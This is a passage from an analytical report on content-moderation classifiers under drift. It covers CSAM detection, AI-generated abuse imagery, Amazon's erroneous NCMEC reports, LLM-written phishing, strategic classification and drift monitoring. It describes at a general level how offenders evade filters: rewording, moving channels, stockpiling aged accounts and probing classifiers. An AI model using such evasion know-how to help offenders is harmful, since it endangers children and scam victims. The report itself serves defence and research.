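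The argument is stronger when applied to classifiers, because abusive messages are rare. Suppose a service carries a billion private messages a day, one in 100,000 of them abusive, and runs the base-case classifier on all of them. It would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 abusive messages and flag about 2 million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 250 would be right. Under the human-confirmation rule, employees would have to read a huge number of innocent people's messages. A real operator would set a much higher threshold and accept lower recall. Hash matching has far fewer false alarms because it looks only for copies of files that someone has already verified.

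Other objections would remain even if the classifier were perfect. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?*, the digital-rights group EDRi raises concerns about what else large companies do with the messages they scan and how few safeguards bind them. One proposed compromise is client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation's reply that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

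Negotiators have the same disagreement over a permanent EU law, which the Commission proposed in 2022. They have provisionally excluded encrypted content. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, at least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search unencrypted messages for known material, novel material and grooming. The Parliament wants searches limited to known material and to specific users, with approval in advance. Its version would allow hash matching on suspects' messages but rule out classifiers on private messages, so companies would have to rely on people reporting novel material there.

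Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. On 2 December the two sides had still not settled important points and were due to finish on 8 December, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). If they fail, the interim rule stays in force until April 2028.

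## Generative tools and abuse material that has never been seen before

A hash list contains only files that somebody has already found and checked. A generative tool makes a new file each time, so the file matches nothing when it first appears. Hash matching saves reviewers work only when files repeat. If reviewers confirm 1,000 images that each exist in 50 copies, the software can remove 50,000 posts. If each of those posts contained a newly generated image, reviewers would have to confirm all 50,000.

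Hash lists still catch later copies of generated images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) adds a generated image to its list if the image could pass for a photograph, because UK law then treats it as one, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But someone who can keep making new images has less reason to repost old ones. People also use generative tools to alter existing abuse images, and a perceptual hash that still matches after resizing may not match after heavier changes.

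### Recognising abuse without a list

To find novel material, a platform needs a classifier that scores what an image shows. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes one that the Polish research institute NASK is building with the hotline Dyżurnet. One model estimates the age of the people in the image, and another decides whether the image is sexually explicit. The system flags an image as CSAM only if it is explicit and shows a minor, so both models have to be right to catch it. If each model caught 90% of the images it should and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 81%.

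The paper deals with the second model, whose best version distinguished explicit from non-explicit images with 90.17% accuracy on 7,688 images that people had reported to the hotline. Labelling every image explicit would have been 64% accurate. Nearly half of the non-explicit images contained nudity or mild erotic content, which made them unusually hard to classify, so the error rate would probably be different on ordinary holiday photographs.

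This design does not depend on how an image was made. A generated image that passes for a photograph should get the same label as a real one, so the arrival of such images is covariate shift, and a good classifier should in principle score both kinds alike. Some changes may even make detection easier. IWF finds that AI-generated abuse images most often depict children aged 7 to 10, while other abuse images most often depict children aged 11 to 13, and younger children should be easier to tell from adults.

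The 90.17% score doesn't establish whether this works in practice. As the paper describes them, the hotline's labels record what an image shows and the age of the people in it, but not whether software made it, so the score can't be calculated separately for photographs and generated images. The researchers also chose their test images at random, without regard to date, which tends to overstate how well a classifier performs.

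The law makes a better test difficult. Possessing CSAM is illegal for nearly everyone, so Gutfeter and colleagues ran their models on an isolated server and received only aggregated results. They could not look at the illegal images to find out why the classifier had failed or to check whether some labels were wrong, as they suspected. They could inspect errors only on legal pictures, where the classifier tended to flag people with food near their mouths or pictures containing a bed. Legal substitutes for the training data also helped little. Adding adult pornography alone lowered accuracy on the hotline's images, and only combining it with ordinary photographs gave the best result.

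Testing on synthetic material is also difficult because engineers cannot lawfully make the test set. In the UK, generating CSAM is illegal even if it is fully synthetic. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the government has also made it illegal to adapt an AI model for that purpose. An organisation legally allowed to hold the material could run a company's classifier on it and return only the totals, as the Polish hotline did. The UK is giving organisations such as IWF the power to test whether AI models can produce CSAM, but this power does not cover testing whether classifiers can detect it.

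Such a test would also go out of date quickly. In July 2024, AI-generated abuse videos flickered and moved jerkily, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). By 2025, realistic full-motion video was common. Recall measured on the earlier videos would be a poor guide to how well a classifier detects the later ones.

### Recognising that an image is synthetic

Deciding whether an image shows abuse is a different task from deciding whether software made it. A platform has to remove the image either way, at least where the law treats generated images and photographs alike. The police need to know whether software made it, because a photograph may show a child who is in danger now.

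More realistic generated images are probably easier for a classifier trained on photographs to recognise as abuse, but harder to identify as synthetic. IWF's analysts used to look for an overly polished finish, but in 2025 they also found grainy, badly lit generated images that looked like ordinary snapshots. In some cases they know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. They record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this.

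Many detectors of synthetic images look for faint traces that a generator leaves in the pixels or in the image's frequency pattern. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors trained on one type of generator do not work well on images from other types, and that resizing or compression destroys the traces. This matters for abuse detection because new generators appear often and images lose detail when people share them. Detectors that use features from large models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, are more accurate and less affected by resizing and compression. Singhi and colleagues report that their detector improved accuracy by 25% over existing methods on widely used generators, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

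Another approach is to record an image's origin when it is made. A company can embed an invisible watermark, attach a signed record of origin or store a hash of every image its generator produces. Amazon, for instance, uses a watermark and signed records for its image models. But compression and screenshots can damage a watermark, and any change to the image invalidates the signature. None of these methods covers an unregistered image that someone made on their own computer with an openly available model. According to the IWF, offenders prefer such models.

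Even a fairly good detector of AI-generated images would be risky to rely on when most abuse images are photographs. IWF recorded 449,298 abuse images in 2025 and identified 4,586 of them, or 1%, as AI-generated. If a detector recognised 90% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 5% of the photographs as synthetic, it would flag about 4,100 generated images and about 22,200 photographs of real abuse. Roughly five in six of the flagged images would be real. If investigators gave these images low priority, they could overlook a child who needs help. They could also spend time searching for a victim who may not exist if the detector mistook a generated image for a photograph.

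The word "synthetic" can also mislead. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) distinguishes fully generated images from AI-edited photographs of real children. Some edits turn a harmless picture into an abusive one, and others alter images of actual abuse in ways that may hide clues to the child's identity and location. The US clearinghouse NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

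Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000. NCMEC's form has had an option to mark files as AI-generated since October 2023. Companies may be unable to tell which files are AI-generated, or may not bother to use the option, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

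### How much there is

The table shows the material IWF confirmed as realistic AI-generated CSAM. The 2024 figure for images is the two-year total of 15,036 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the other counts.

| Period | Images | Videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January–June 2026 | 6,310 | not in the published count |

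The number of videos rose about 265-fold in one year, while still images fell by about a third. IWF notes that openly available video generators spread widely in 2025, and its analysts have the impression that some people moved from making images to making videos. This shift matters for detection because fewer Tech Coalition members have child-abuse classifiers for video than for images.

Growth in 2026 also looks much faster when measured against 2025, because the total fell that year. IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey gives the increase as 40%, from a 2025 total of 4,512, which is slightly lower than the total in the table. But the half-year count is still below the total for 2024. If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 80% above the 2024 total, which is still rapid growth.

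These counts cover only what a small team found, and IWF warns that they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. As generated images become more realistic, analysts may also record more of them as photographs, so the true number could be higher. In 2023 IWF found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images, not all of them illegal, on a single dark-web forum in one month. IWF cannot reach images that people make and keep on their own devices or share through encrypted channels.

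IWF cites a survey by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The survey counted children, regardless of what happened to the images, while IWF counts files that its analysts have assessed. The gap between the two figures suggests that hotlines see only a small part of the problem.

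### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC's count of AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from one company's faulty scan of training data.

Amazon checked billions of publicly available images and videos before using them to train its AI models. It removed possible CSAM and reported it to NCMEC through an account named Amazon AI Services, which filed 30,759 reports in all of 2024. In the first half of 2025, Amazon accounted for 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports NCMEC received, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

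NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, ticking it meant that the file was believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for other reasons, including when they found known abuse images in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, and her colleagues had discussed this ambiguity with NCMEC in February 2025. In July the New York Times published the half-year figure under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Other coverage and a press release for a US Senate bill treated the number the same way.

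The correction took about six months. In late January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon said none of the reports it had submitted concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports from early 2025 therefore involved no generated images. Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before, and that the reports had contained neither the files nor their hashes, so its staff could not check them.

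Amazon made 1,098,047 reports from its training-data scans in 2025. Pfefferkorn first took them to be genuine matches with known CSAM. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%), which it found were not CSAM. The retracted reports equal about one in 20 of the 21.3 million NCMEC received that year from all sources.

The scan still gave the right answer for almost every file. If Amazon checked two billion files, it wrongly flagged about 0.05% of the harmless ones. But at most about two files in a million were confirmed as CSAM, so there were at least about 250 false alarms for every true match. Amazon had the same problem as the base-case classifier scanning a billion private messages, even though it was matching hashes, which usually produces far fewer false alarms.

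How far a loose limit can raise false matches follows from a formula in Singhi and colleagues. If two unrelated images have k-bit hashes and each pair of bits agrees by chance half the time, the probability that the hashes differ in at most d places is

P = [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)] / 2ᵏ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k positions. For a 96-bit hash, P is about 1 in 100 billion if d is 16 and about 1 in 270 million if d is 20. Checking a billion harmless files against a list of a million hashes would then produce about 10,000 false matches with the stricter limit and about 3.7 million with the looser one. Real hashes are less random than this, and Amazon did not publish its settings, so the example only shows how sensitive such a system is to the limit.

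Human checking would have stopped the false reports, but it would have required a million reviews. Amazon Photos, the company's photo-storage service, does have people verify each hash match, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. Amazon says it has since improved the training-data scan and will include information that investigators can use.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published on 31 March, divides the 1.5 million AI-related reports as follows.

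| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's training-data scans | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, excluding Amazon's scans | over 12,000 |
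| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | over 3,000 |

The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000, which leaves roughly 70,000 reports unexplained. Only about 7,000, fewer than one in 200 of all reports, clearly concern someone who made or had AI-generated CSAM. Google's figure of more than 182,000 reports "involving AI-generated content" seems to combine that row with the two about users who altered files or tried to generate new ones. Most of those reports concern existing abuse files that people used with an AI tool, and some may not have led to a new image.

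These rows also show that a hash list remains useful when a company runs an AI tool on its own servers. The company can check each uploaded file against the list before the tool produces anything, and some uploads may be known files even though the output would be new.

### Grok and the nudify apps

A hash check on uploads cannot help when the uploaded picture is an ordinary photograph of a clothed person. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, presented this problem around the turn of 2026, when people used it to make sexualised images of adults and children. IWF cites a Guardian article of 22 January 2026 about a study that estimated Grok had generated about three million such images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute.

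The estimate covers sexualised images of all kinds, including many that may not be illegal, so it cannot be compared with IWF's counts of criminal material. There is little evidence on how many of the images met the legal definition of CSAM. In January IWF's analysts found 16 images on a dark-web forum, where a user claimed to have made them with Grok. Three were criminal under UK law, and the analysts considered eight others exploitative. IWF could not verify that Grok had made the images.

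Users of such forums mostly avoided Grok because they feared that a company running a tool on its own servers could identify them, and some forums banned people who tried to use it for CSAM. This suggests that the Grok images came largely from ordinary users of a mainstream product who had a new capability and little fear of consequences. For classifiers this is abrupt drift, since a change in one product can produce large numbers of a new kind of image within days. But the product's operator has the photograph, the request and the result, so it can refuse the request or block the output. When a person runs a model at home, no operator has that information.

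EU policymakers were outraged over Grok that January, according to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. In a statement included in IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, the UK government responded to the episode by announcing faster action to ban the creation of intimate AI images of people without their consent.

Nudify apps are dedicated products that do much the same thing. They produce a fake nude image from a photograph of a clothed person, and by 2025 some could also produce sexual videos. They take little skill to use, and many of the people who use them on children are children themselves. The UK Safer Internet Centre found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with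 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports also include images altered without AI.

A classifier can recognise that such an image is explicit, but it usually cannot tell that the image is fake or that the person shown never agreed to it, which the victim often knows. Once a child reports an image, hashing it helps platforms find more copies, so victims' reports are more valuable here than for most kinds of abuse.

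Advertising for such tools is a separate detection problem. According to IWF, in 2025 members of the public clicked on advertisements on mainstream social media that led to AI companion sites, which offered explicit chats with simulated children and could generate criminal images. An advertisement like this need not contain any abusive image, so a classifier that scores pictures for abuse may have nothing to flag, because the evidence is on the linked site. However, platforms review advertisements and know who paid for them, so they have more information than they do about an anonymous post.

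In February 2026, the IWF, NCMEC and five other organisations called on governments to ban nudify tools and make them inaccessible everywhere. The UK has moved to ban them. As long as the tools remain legal in some countries, platforms elsewhere will still have to find advertisements for them and the images they produce.

### Text written by language models

Language models, like image generators, can produce new material that detection tools have not seen before. Many spam filters look for copies or near-copies of reported messages, but a model can write a different version for every recipient. It can also remove the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrases that used to give many scams away. NCMEC warns that offenders can use generative tools to create fake accounts and approach children through them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that AI agents might one day automate such approaches.

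This example uses invented numbers to show how a phishing filter could lose accuracy. Phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, make up 1% of all messages. Half of them are clumsily worded, compared with 5% of honest messages, so clumsy wording multiplies the odds of phishing by 10. Links to very new websites appear in 40% of phishing messages and 1% of honest ones, so such a link multiplies the odds by 40. If the two signs are independent, a message with both has an 80% chance of being phishing.

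Now the scammers use a language model, and their wording becomes as good as everyone else's. The old filter still treats good wording as a sign of honesty, so it gives a well-written message with a link to a new website a score of only 18%. The correct score is now 29%, because wording no longer separates the two groups at all. Retraining would raise the score to 29%, but the operator would need some other kind of evidence to get back to 80%.

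The real loss is hard to measure. A fair test would run human-written and machine-written scams of the same kind and period through the same filter. Comparing new machine-written messages with an old collection of human-written ones would also measure changes in topics and tricks, which can lower accuracy by themselves, as the changing news did for the German newspaper's classifier. The test would also need to measure false alarms on honest messages as well as recall on machine-written scams, especially since many honest people now write with the same models.

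For that reason, a detector of machine-written text is a poor substitute for a scam detector. As with images, the two tasks are different, and here solving one helps little with the other. If half of all phishing messages and half of all honest messages were machine-written, even a perfect detector of machine writing would give no information about whether a message was phishing.

Signals that a language model does not change are more promising. In the spam attack that Meta describes, the shared malicious link would still identify the posts even if each one were worded differently. The age of an account, the speed at which it sends messages and the way other people respond to it also do not depend on how well the text is written. A filter that relies mainly on such signals should lose less accuracy than one that relies on wording.

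## How offenders adapt to enforcement

A filter that relies on clumsy wording becomes less useful once scammers can write well with almost no effort or expense. Any other signal a classifier uses can become less useful in the same way. Offenders gain when a post or account stays up, but they lose money, time or customers when they change whatever gives them away. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers when the people being classified weigh that gain against those losses.

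The basic model has one rule. Let x be the features of an offender's post or account, x′ a version that the classifier would let through, c(x, x′) the cost of changing one into the other, and G the gain from getting past the threshold. The offender makes the change if

G > c(x, x′)

and otherwise carries on as before or gives up. The cost includes lost business. A spammer can easily delete a link to a malicious site, but the message then no longer does what the spammer wanted.

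### A cheap signal and a costly one

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to scammers, and each scam account that stays up is worth €20 to its owner. In last year's data, engineers find that 80% of scam profiles contain a particular phrase and 60% link to an outside payment page. Each of these signals also appears in 1% of honest profiles.

Rewording the profile costs a scammer €0.50. Giving up the link costs more, because victims then have to pay in a less convenient way. The cost is €15 for a quarter of the scammers who use a link and €50 for the rest. The table shows what happens if the platform acts on either signal alone.

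| | Telltale phrase | Payment link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scam accounts flagged in last year's data | 800 | 600 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Precision in last year's data | 45% | 38% |
| Scam accounts flagged after scammers adapt | 0 | 450 |
| Precision after scammers adapt | 0% | 31% |

The phrase has higher recall and precision than the link in testing, but it is worthless after deployment, while the link still catches three-quarters of the scams it caught before. Testing on past data cannot show this, even with a time-ordered split, if all the data come from before scammers had a reason to change.

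The outcome also depends on how much offenders gain from each account. If the platform found scam accounts sooner, so that each was worth only €10, no offender would give up the link, but all of them would if each was worth €60. Costs can change too, and language models have made rewording cheaper.

### From spam filters to performative prediction

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters malicious messages. They pointed out that existing methods for handling drift allowed for data that changed over time, but not in response to the classifier.

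In one study's model of spam filtering, the filter adds up the evidence from each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through. For example, if a message is 3 points over the threshold and each point costs at least €1 to remove, the spammer would have to spend at least €3. If getting through is worth only €2, the spammer leaves the message alone. Messages just over the threshold are therefore the most likely to change. In the study's spam experiments, a filter that anticipated such changes could do much better than a standard one.

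The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter completely. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple linear classifiers and demonstrated them on real spam data.

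*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that everyone adapts, including honest people. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well and starts to use the number of books in admissions, which parents can increase by buying more. For certain kinds of cost, the paper's solution is to raise the threshold by as much as people are willing to pay to pass it. The drawback is that honest people who would have passed the old threshold may now have to pay as well.

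Researchers tested a classifier designed to anticipate how spammers adapt, using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. The researchers assumed that features such as links and followers were ten times as hard for spammers to change as features such as the number of words. The classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even when spammers adapted only a little and these assumptions were partly wrong. However, the researchers set the difficulty values by hand and calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real spammers adapt.

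Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped the cost function and described only its result. If a platform deploys a model with parameters θ, it will meet data from a distribution D(θ), which depends on the model. Retraining means choosing the model that does best on the data produced by the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ)

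A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it gives the same model. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, and β and γ describe the smoothness and curvature of the loss. Retraining converges to the stable model if ε is less than γ/β, because each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance falls below 1% of its original size after seven rounds. If offenders react so strongly that ε exceeds γ/β, retraining may never converge.

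*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example in which each new model provokes the opposite outcome, so retraining alternates between two answers forever. A gang with two equally good scripts could cause the same cycle on a platform that always blocks the script it saw last. The platform would do better to keep watching for both. A penalty on large changes between model versions, one of the remedies the paper lists, has a similar purpose, but a stable classifier can still miss a lot of abuse.

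Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), researchers typically assume that everyone has the same cost function and that the platform knows it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) lets costs differ between people and remain hidden from the platform. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers people who return repeatedly and may therefore accept a loss now to influence the next version of the classifier. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether people calculate so carefully.

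The usual model of strategic classification has the platform move first and everyone else respond. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), a platform that updates faster than people adapt ends up responding to them instead. Frequent retraining can therefore leave a platform responding to offenders, although one facing abrupt drift may have to retrain often anyway.

For abuse detection, the most serious omission from formal models of adaptation is probably the invention of new methods. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, but a new generative tool can change what offenders do while the classifier stays the same. These models also mostly treat adaptation as a change to measured features, whereas offenders can move to another service or hire someone else to do part of the work.

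### Changed surface form

The simplest adaptation is to express the same abuse in different words or pictures. Researchers began to test classifiers for this systematically around 2020. HateCheck, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, consists of 3,728 short test cases for 29 abilities, such as recognising a threat or a slur with altered spelling. Some are harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The classifiers of the time relied too heavily on particular keywords and often flagged these sentences. HatemojiCheck, by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, followed in 2021 with 3,930 statements that use emoji, and exposed further weaknesses.

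Those results come from an older generation of models. In the Chinese test of new abusive terms, Gemini 3 Flash did far better than older systems. But a good score on a fixed list is weak evidence that a model will catch new evasions, because offenders can use terms that aren't on the list.

Platforms report the same kind of adaptation in pictures and links. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) describes advertisers of nudify apps who used harmless images to get past nudity detection and replaced websites as fast as the company blocked them. Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for these apps between November 2025 and January 2026. It has also built detectors that can identify the advertisements even when they contain no nudity.

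One response is to look for something that offenders reuse while the wording varies. The August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a system that looks for links to a terrorist group's publications on file-sharing sites. It found just over 100 links in more than 10,000 comments and shares, or roughly one link for every hundred posts. Meta reports 100% precision, but precision does not measure how many links the system missed, and new links on disposable sites are easy to create.

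### Changed channel

Offenders can also do the incriminating part of their work where the classifier does not cover it. Meta disabled more than 2,000 accounts in an investment-scam network based mainly in Ghana and Nigeria. The network used Facebook and Instagram mostly for preparation and carried out the fraud on outside websites and in private messages. Meta found the network through email addresses supplied by an American centre that coordinates work on fraud against older people. In the earlier formula for reports, these scammers lowered v, the share of abuse that the company can examine, and retraining its classifiers would not have raised it.

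Offenders can also return to services they had left. Some terrorist networks moved back towards Facebook and Instagram in 2024 and early 2025 because enforcement changed elsewhere.

Scam centres in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups often force trafficked people to defraud others, have moved. According to Meta, activity from Myanmar fell to negligible levels by the end of 2025, while centres in northern Cambodia declined and those in the south grew. The southern centres focus particularly on illegal gambling, whereas those in Myanmar favoured long romance and investment scams. A classifier would therefore have to detect a different mix of scams from different places.

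It is hard to say how far these moves were a response to enforcement, because Myanmar also had a civil war, Cambodia and Thailand fought over their border, and the US imposed sanctions. The company removed 10.9 million accounts linked to such groups in 2025, but it doesn't claim that the removals alone caused the moves.

### Changed conduct

Some offenders change whom they impersonate. Meta removed a network of about 23,000 romance scammers who posed as doctors, whereas earlier networks had mostly posed as soldiers. As Meta got better at detecting fake videos of global celebrities, investment scammers also switched to impersonating local doctors, financial advisers and military personnel, whose identities victims find harder to check.

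Meta reports that its detection systems contributed to a fall of over 80% in user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities, but some of that fall may reflect scammers' move to less famous people. The March edition describes user reports as a measure that holds up well when scammers change tactics, though it notes that users under-report. The August edition gives reason to doubt that measure, since people who give to a fake charity often never learn that they were cheated.

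New accounts are suspicious and ageing one takes time, but offenders can also reduce the cost per account by creating them in bulk and letting them age. Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, created mainly in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing for later sale or use. Such accounts do almost nothing, so classifiers that score behaviour can't detect them. Meta found them partly through names that no native speaker would use. In the terms of the worked example, mass production had cut the cost of an aged account from perhaps €50 to well under €15.

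Influence networks, which use fake identities to sway public opinion, provide the clearest sequence of changes. From late 2024, the Russian operation Doppelganger placed many crude advertisements, which Meta says it usually blocked before anyone saw them. The operation stopped abruptly in late January 2026 and returned in March with a new target, Hungary. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it set up smaller campaigns with their own news brands and invented people.

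Enforcement seems to have pushed these operators from a method that reached almost nobody to one that reached some people. According to Meta, the old operation built no audience, but one of the new campaigns, aimed at Armenia's election, had about 9,600 followers on Facebook pages and 10,400 on Instagram. Those numbers are small, and some followers may be fake, but they give some reason to doubt Meta's argument that steady pressure degrades the quality of such operations and reduces their reach.

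All of this evidence comes from a company that describes its own work and chooses which cases to publish. The company also has a financial interest in how people see the problem. According to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*, the company projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Some scams may stay up because offenders adapt quickly and others because the company set its thresholds too high, but the published cases don't show which scams stayed up for which reason.

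### What removals teach

Every removal gives an offender information. An offender with many accounts can compare those that were removed with those that survived and guess what made the difference. Faster and more specific removals make this easier. Keeping the classifier secret helps only for a while, as Hardt and colleagues note, because outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions.

A platform can make it harder for offenders to learn what triggered a removal by waiting and removing many accounts at once. Waiting also gives investigators time to map a network, so that the remaining accounts can't quickly rebuild it. It can improve the training labels too, because early removal can leave an account's purpose unclear. Meta disables most scam-centre accounts before they contact anyone, so it often cannot tell what kind of scam they were for. Platforms also have reason to coordinate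 removals with police operations, since early removals could warn suspects. The Record describes an operation in Bangkok in which Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts and Thai police arrested 21 people.

The case against waiting is that people get hurt in the meantime. A hypothetical example shows how long the benefit has to last. Scammers open 100 accounts a day, and each account defrauds one person a day for 30 days unless the platform removes it. The classifier catches 80% of accounts until the scammers work out how it operates, and 40% after that. Engineers will replace it on day 60.

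If the platform removes scam accounts as soon as it detects them, the scammers learn its detection method after 10 days. The platform misses 20% of new accounts during those 10 days and 60% during the next 50, and each missed account claims 30 victims. New accounts therefore claim an average of 6 victims each in the first period and 18 in the second, which makes 96,000 victims at 100 new accounts a day. If the platform removes accounts once a week, each caught account stays up for an average of 3.5 days, and the averages rise to 8.8 and 19.4. Weekly removal therefore leads to fewer victims only if the scammers take more than about 19 days to learn the method, nearly twice as long as under immediate removal.

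Delaying enforcement to protect a classifier might be realistic for spam that does little harm per day, but it does more harm than good for scams that empty bank accounts. Platforms should not leave up known CSAM or credible threats to protect a classifier. A partial solution is to hide a post or block an account's messages at once and close the account later. But a wrongly flagged user who doesn't know about the restriction cannot appeal it.

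Meta combines large removals with continuous ones. Against one terrorist organisation active in Syria and Iraq, it removed about 1,100 accounts and other assets in December 2024 and about 4,300 more during two weeks in February 2025. Between rounds, automated systems looked for returning members. Members complained that their work was getting harder, and some wanted to leave Meta's platforms. But the organisation had not given up, and Meta needed further rounds into early 2026. These figures don't show how much of the effect came from the timing of the removals and how much from their size.

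### Training on examples written to fool a classifier

Engineers can also try to invent evasions before offenders do. For DynaHate, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked trained annotators to write posts intended to fool a hate-speech classifier. They retrained the classifier on these posts and repeated the process over four rounds, producing about 40,000 examples. Annotators fooled the classifier with about 55% of their attempts in the first round and about 28% in the fourth. Accuracy on the HateCheck test rose from about 60% to about 95%. But some of the same researchers worked on both DynaHate and HateCheck, so the training examples and the test may reflect similar ideas about what is difficult.

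Kirk and colleagues trained models on 5,912 emoji examples written to fool the classifier. The models became substantially better at recognising hate expressed with emoji and remained good at recognising hate in plain text.

These gains apply to evasions that the annotators could think of. In *Hatevolution*, models trained on more rounds of such examples performed no better on language from later years. Annotators write in the language of their own time and cannot anticipate an insult that depends on next year's news.

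About 54% of DynaHate's examples are hateful, so a platform also needs to correct the scores of a classifier trained on them for prior shift before using those scores. The method addresses only changes in surface form, and the 575,000 dormant accounts contained almost no text for such a classifier to analyse.

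## How platforms notice drift

Offenders change their methods without warning, so a platform has to find out from its own data that a classifier has got worse. Some monitors need no labels and give results within minutes, but they measure changes in the data, which may not mean that the classifier is missing more abuse. Others measure the abuse itself, but they need human judgement, which is slow and expensive.

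### Comparing new posts with old ones

The cheapest monitor measures how much this week's posts differ from the posts the classifier was trained on. Let P be the distribution of some feature in the old posts, such as short strings of characters, Q its distribution in the new posts, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

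In the worked shock, the new type of abuse makes up 1% of all posts. Even if those posts shared no character strings with older posts, the distance would be only about 0.07. To reach 0.30, about 17% of all posts would have to share no strings with older posts. Real abuse consists mostly of ordinary words, so the true distance would be far smaller than 0.07, and a big news story could easily cause a larger one.

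A two-sample test estimates how probable a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, takes one number per post, compares the shares of old and new posts below each value, and finds the largest gap. With 10,000 posts from each period, the gap must be about 1.9 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The new type in the worked shock cannot open a gap of more than one point, so the test would usually miss it. With a million posts from each period, a gap of 0.2 points is enough, so the test could detect the shock, but a football final might also trigger it.

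Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on two standard image collections. They added noise to the images, rotated them or removed part of one class, at several strengths, and checked how often each method detected the change. The best method overall ran the test on a classifier's output scores instead of on the images. With 1,000 images, it detected 70% of shifts, compared with 54% for tests on raw pixels.

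Small or partial shifts were much harder to detect. Even with 10,000 images, the score-based test found all of the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. It detected 86% of shifts that affected every image and 66% of those that affected a tenth of the images. The shock in the worked example affects an even smaller share, one post in a hundred.

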